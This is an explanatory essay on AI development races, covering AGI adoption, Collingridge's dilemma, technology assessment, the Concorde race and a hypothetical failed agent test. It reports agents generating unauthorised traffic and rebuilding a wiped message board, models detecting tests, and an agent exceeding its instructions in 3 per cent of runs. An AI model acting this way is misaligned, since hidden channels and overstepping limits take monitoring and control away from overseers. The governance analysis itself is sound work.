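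Suppose country A gets a new kind of AI a year before country B, but the share of firms that use it well grows by 3 percentage points a year in A and 5 in B. B catches up two and a half years after A gets the AI. After ten years, 45 per cent of B's firms use it well, compared with 30 per cent of A's. A's head start adds 3 points to its share, and A could have gained more by teaching its firms to use AI slightly faster.

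The figures on adoption mostly support this account. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms that said they used AI to produce goods or services rose from less than 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 per cent in August 2025, and it has kept rising since. That is fast for a business technology, but the models have improved much faster. In late 2025 ARC Prize still thought that AGI needed new ideas, and less than a year later Astra had saturated ARC Prize's newest test. OpenAI also reports a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

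A country can also be behind and still spread its technology, as the popularity of Chinese open models shows. China's plan to use AI throughout its economy fits Ding's argument. If he is right, Washington is preparing for the wrong contest by focusing on reaching AGI first.

Supporters of racing have good replies. Aschenbrenner, for example, expects AI that can work like a remote employee, which a firm could hire without reorganizing. Such a system would avoid much of the delay that firms faced in adopting electricity. It would still need access to a firm's records, and somebody would have to answer for its mistakes, but these obstacles may take years rather than decades to overcome.

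The second reply is stronger. An intelligence explosion requires AI to spread through AI research, not through the economy. A few companies do that research, and their staff are unusually keen to use AI. Amodei already credits AI's work on its own successors for the faster progress of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to run into limits too, because systems must learn many skills from slow and costly experience in the real world. That argument applies better to medicine or driving than to writing software.

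Ding's evidence also comes from technologies that made countries richer. The atomic bomb made a country powerful before anyone had found a civilian use for nuclear energy. The choice between the two accounts therefore depends on whether AGI would be more like electricity or more like the bomb, which is the same disagreement as the one over a decisive strategic advantage. Someone unsure which account is right can still conclude that training engineers and helping firms use AI are worthwhile under either, whereas rushing to be first is worthwhile under only one.

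### What the word can't change

The social construction of technology has critics of its own. Langdon Winner, who argued that some technologies suit some forms of government better than others, attacked the approach in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He had several complaints:

- Its followers explain how a technology came about and lose interest in what it then does to people.
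- They study the groups that took part in the argument, and miss those that never had a chance to.
- They overlook deeper forces, such as economic power, that decide which groups get a say.
- They decline to judge whether the outcome was good.

A study of the groups that define AGI would cover companies, governments, researchers and benchmark makers, but it could easily leave out the people who label training data or live beside a data center. It might also treat the groups as equals, although Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that even the best universities have a fraction of the computing power that large companies use. A company that can afford to train the largest models can pursue its own definition of AGI whether or not anyone else accepts it.

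*The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* defends constructivism, arguing that Winner misunderstands its kind of relativism and that this relativism does not prevent people from judging and acting. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, notes that some philosophers criticise the approach while others borrow from it. Andrew Feenberg, one of those who borrow from it, combines the study of particular designs and the disputes over them with a political critique of technological society, including its part in climate change, in *Critical Constructivism*. His version seems the most useful here, since it can be used to examine both who chose AGI and whether the choice was a good one.

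The approach also has a limit that Winner's complaints don't fully cover. A system that can break into computers will be able to do so whatever anyone calls it, just as a rider can break a leg whatever people think a bicycle is for. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity while ARC Prize was declining to call it AGI, and the rating did not depend on the name. In its announcement, the company also claimed a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. If every company dropped the word AGI, they would still compete to sell the best programming agents, and those agents would still get better at hacking.

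Replacing AGI as the goal would weaken the argument for haste more than it would reduce the danger. A contest to sell the best programming agent has no finish line, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model makes it easier for rivals to hold back. Safety rules don't need the term AGI either. OpenAI's framework already bases its limits on particular abilities, and a regulator or a treaty could do the same. Two governments that will never agree on what AGI is might still agree that neither wants the other's models getting into its power grid.

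## How should a development race be judged while it is still running?

Governments can agree to keep AI out of each other's power grids because they already know what an attack on a grid would do. They can only guess what most of AGI's effects would be, and by the time they know, it may be too late to change course. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. Others have since developed methods for dealing with it, which have a mixed record but suggest useful questions to ask about a race before it ends.

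### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they learn of them while they can still change the technology. In the early years they can change it easily but don't know what to change, and by the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By 1980 everyone could see the harm, but whole cities depended on cars. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI likewise became apparent only after companies had released it widely.

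The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. The legal scholar Edward Parson reviewed about forty years of experience in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He found that regulators have done fairly well in three situations:

- The harm works in a familiar way, as with most pollution.
- A few competent organisations run the dangerous systems, as with nuclear power and airlines.
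- The danger comes from research that public funders can halt, as with early genetic engineering in the 1970s.

They have done worse when the harm works in a new way, when it depends on how people use the technology, or when one name covers many different things. Parson put AI in the last group. But only a few companies train the most powerful models, and training them requires huge data centers, so this part of AI is more like nuclear power. Regulators may therefore find frontier AI easier to control than to predict.

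Even developers who recognize a danger may not act on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies that knew their products were harmful and sold them anyway, and warns that competition could lead AI developers to do the same.

### What a race does to the dilemma

Suppose a technology's harms become clear two years after launch, and the technology becomes too expensive to change after four. Regulators then have two years in which they know what is wrong and can still fix it. Suppose a race makes companies spread the technology twice as fast, so that it becomes too expensive to change after two years. People will learn about the harms sooner, because more users run into them, but studies and court cases will take as long as before. If the harms become clear after a year and a half, regulators have only six months to act.

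Supporters of speed can fairly reply that in this example people find out about the harms six months earlier. That helps a company that can fix a fault in a week much more than it helps a legislature.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and to check it. If a company finishes a model every two months and its checkers need three months for each, after a year it has six models and has checked four. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard this backlog as a choice rather than a limit of science, since a company could wait for its checkers. *The Moral Check* (2026) proposes automated checks that run as fast as companies release software. These would help with faults people have already thought of, but frontier models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

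A warning can also go unrecognised for weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. The company wiped the message board its agents had been using, and the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

Collingridge also thought that competition between companies or countries makes it harder to change course. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that competitors concentrate on improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives. Collingridge described a related trap in energy planning, the "hedging circle". Planners feared a shortage more than waste, so they made generous forecasts of demand and built power stations to match. Customers then used the extra electricity, which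 seemed to confirm the forecasts.

A race to AGI could work the same way. A company that fears coming second more than it fears overspending will order too many chips, and the uses it then finds for them will seem to justify the order. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic still postponed its next model that November, so such commitments do not rule out a delay of some weeks, though a year's pause would be much harder to afford.

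### Decisions that people can correct

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He doubted that predictions would get much better, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and do little damage before they are fixed. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because they are the most expensive to reverse.

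By this standard, some decisions about AI are much better than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. A release to a hundred vetted customers is easier to correct than a release to everyone. Building a data center is expensive, but the decision is easier to correct than building a nuclear power station because the owner can put a data center to other uses.

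Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had said people can't predict early on. Croy adds that a less flexible approach may be reasonable when time is short, as in the race to the Moon or the search for an AIDS treatment. Supporters of racing could make the same argument about AGI.

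Croy's own solution is less helpful to them. He thinks people can usually predict some consequences, and that at least some of the paths they pursue should be easy to correct. But in a race to AGI, every competitor may take the same fast path. Many experts also expect severe failures, so it is worth giving up a lot to be able to correct them.

### Four methods and their record

**Technology assessment** is the study of what a new technology will do to society, carried out before a government commits itself to it. The National Research Council's *Technology* (1969) was an early American study of how to do this. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports. In 1984 one of its papers concluded that a near-perfect missile defence in space was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. President Reagan's missile defence programme continued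 anyway, and Congress closed the office in 1995. Parson thinks assessments have rarely guided decisions in advance and have often turned into paperwork. Some European parliaments still have assessment offices.

Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch scholars developed in the 1980s, is a way of deciding who else should influence a design while engineers are still working on it. In Dutch research on nanotechnology, for example, organisers brought scientists, companies and regulators together to discuss possible futures. Genus and Stirling observe that such work has mostly involved insiders, and that citizens have been a secondary concern. The method also requires companies to discuss unfinished designs, which companies in a race have good reason to hide.

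**Responsible innovation** is an approach in which researchers anticipate the effects of their work, question their own motives, listen to the public and change course in response. The European Union made it a theme of its Horizon 2020 research programme. It affected a British experiment in 2011, in which researchers planned to spray water from a balloon a kilometre up, as a step towards cooling the climate with particles. Their funders had made the test depend on an independent review, and the reviewers asked for more public consultation. The researchers cancelled the test in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent. The reviewers had influence because the funders could withhold permission. Genus and Stirling worry that officials more often use responsible innovation to decide how to carry out a plan than to choose between plans.

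**Differential technology development**, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. OpenAI followed this logic when it gave its most capable hacking model to vetted defenders first. The method suits a race better than the other three because a developer can work on protection without a rival's consent. But it is hard to tell which technologies protect people, since a tool that finds security flaws for defenders will also find them for thieves. There is little evidence so far of how well the method works.

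### The race to build a supersonic airliner

In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. American companies already dominated the market for jet airliners, and the two governments feared losing what remained of their own industries. The Soviet Union began work on the Tu-144 to show that its technology was as good as the West's.

The United States joined the race in June 1963, just after Pan Am took options on six Concordes. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, quotes President Kennedy's call to "maintain this Nation's lead in long-range aircraft". In private, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, he said of the French president, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle." His officials pointed out that they had been studying the idea for some time.

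The Americans soon fell behind. The government chose Boeing to build the plane, the 2707, but its movable wings were so heavy that it could not carry enough passengers, and the company had to start again. The Tu-144 first flew in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969. American Heritage reports that Concorde was then due to enter service in 1972 and Boeing's plane in 1978, and that 16 airlines held options on 74 Concordes.

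Meanwhile, several kinds of scrutiny were raising doubts about whether the race was worth winning:

- **Tests on the public:** in 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months. About a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could not learn to live with the sonic booms. A plane that could fly at full speed only over the sea would have a much smaller market.
- **Independent advice:** a panel of presidential advisers under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government stop paying for the plane. The White House kept the report secret, but Garwin testified against the plane in Congress.
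- **Economics:** Gizmodo quotes a New York Times article of the period that asked why the plane needed government money if its commercial prospects were good.

The Senate rejected new funds in December 1970, HistoryLink reports, and voted 51 to 46 in March 1971 to end the programme. Time's *How the SST Died* describes senators voting no despite a personal appeal from President Nixon. In May the Senate refused to revive it. According to HistoryNet, supporters argued that the government had already spent $1 billion and that airlines had ordered 122 planes. But continuing would not have recovered the money, and the orders were worth little if the plane would lose money. Environmental groups received much of the credit, but the Senate debated mainly whether the plane made economic sense. Boeing's cancellation put 7,500 people out of work.

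Britain and France gained little from winning the race to build a supersonic airliner. Concorde entered regular service in 1976, but only British Airways and Air France bought it. They flew 14 between them until 2003, and British and French taxpayers never recovered the development cost. The Soviet Tu-144, which had flown first, carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing did very well with the 747, a slower plane that was much cheaper per seat. Concorde's defenders say the British-French partnership prepared the way for Airbus, later Boeing's main rival, but that benefit came from cooperating, not from being first.

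The senators were also lucky, because fuel prices rose sharply from 1973, which hurt a fuel-intensive aircraft more than its critics could have known in 1971.

### Five questions to ask about any race

The airliner race and the theories of technology suggest five questions:

| Question | Supersonic airliner | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **What is the finish line?** | A profitable airliner, though governments also cared about flying first | Disputed, from a test score to lasting dominance |
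| **Who set it?** | Governments and manufacturers, before most airlines had committed themselves | Companies, officials and the makers of tests |
| **Does the winner control the result?** | Yes | Only if alignment succeeds |
| **What becomes irreversible?** | Mostly money already spent | Possibly loss of control, or a rival's dominance |
| **Who can stop it?** | Congress, by refusing money | Each company for its own models; governments only in part |

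Concorde is an imperfect guide to AGI. Critics could estimate the plane's prospects from its seats, fuel and noise, but nobody can do the same for a system meant to do almost anything. AI already earns money, so companies would continue developing it without government support. A country that lost the airliner race could buy the winner's plane, whereas supporters of racing think the loser of an AGI race might never recover. Concorde still shows that fear of falling behind can distract a government from asking what winning is worth, and that outsiders can sometimes answer that question before the race ends. It does not show that the AGI race is not worth winning.

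The last question is easy to answer vaguely, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want every answer to include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a way of stopping that somebody has used or tested. They would rather a company admit that it has never stopped anything than describe its procedures. The number they find most informative is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.

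### A failed test with a rival close behind

Suppose a developer plans to release an AI agent next week. In testing, the agent went beyond its instructions in 3 runs out of 100. Repairs will take eight weeks, and a rival will probably release a similar agent in six. The developer's managers have to decide whether to delay the release until the repairs are done.

A product launch isn't the finish line in the race to AGI. If the developer waits, it loses eight weeks of sales, and for two of those weeks the rival has the market to itself. Even someone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage has little reason to insist on the launch, because that advantage would come from building and using powerful AI, not from selling this agent. Sales do help pay for the next model, so the delay sets the developer back somewhat.

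**Who set it?** The company chose the launch date and can choose another.

**Does the winner control the result?** The failed test is direct evidence that it does not. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, an agent that performs 10,000 tasks a day would exceed its instructions 300 times a day. The true rate might be lower if the test was harder than ordinary work, and the developer should find out whether it was before releasing the agent.

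A race can be judged partly by which of its consequences are irreversible. A company can withdraw an agent from its own servers, but it can't undo a break-in or a theft of data. A delay is easy to correct, because the company can launch as soon as the repairs work.

Someone must have the authority to stop the company's own tests and use of the agent, as well as its launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want any objection to be recorded before the decision and to come from someone whose pay does not depend on the launch.

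Who decides when to launch an agent matters, as a hypothetical example shows. If waiting costs the company $200 million and a serious break-in would do $5 billion of damage, waiting benefits society if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 4 percentage points. If the company would have to pay only $1 billion of the damage, waiting benefits the company only if the chance falls by more than 20 points. When the reduction is between 4 and 20 points, a rational company launches an agent that the public would want it to hold back.

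The developer should probably wait in this case. The strongest argument against waiting is that customers may switch to a rival's agent that is no safer. That is a reason to offer a restricted version to a few customers, perhaps without internet access, while the repairs continue, but not a good reason for a full launch.

### What these theories leave out

None of these methods can show whether the chance of a break-in would fall by 4 points or 20. Nobody has reliable figures for the largest dangers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and concluded that researchers can neither prove nor disprove such futures, so they can only judge them more or less plausible. They recommend paying more attention to how AI is embedded in society now.

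Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, also wants forecasts based on present systems, and warns that belief in AGI leads people to trust fragile software too much. This is good advice, but it supports his doubts less well now than when he called AI "hopelessly stupid", less than a year before the Hugging Face break-in.

Collingridge also based his theory on slower technologies. A power station takes years to build, so assessors have time to write a report, but a panel that needs six months to examine an AI model may find that the company has already replaced it. Genus and Stirling concede that his preference for small steps fits poorly with urgent problems such as climate change, and an intelligence explosion would leave far less time to respond.

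Critics are right that assessment has no force when the assessors can only advise. Garwin's panel could not stop the airliner, but the Senate could, because it controlled the funding. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a laboratory start by publishing who decides and how long checking takes, which it can do alone. Contracts would later give outsiders the power to stop a release, and laws would make the arrangement permanent.

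Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by an amount officials fixed in advance, so nobody has to decide in a panic. Developers could likewise agree, before any of them knows whose model will fail, on test results that would delay a release.
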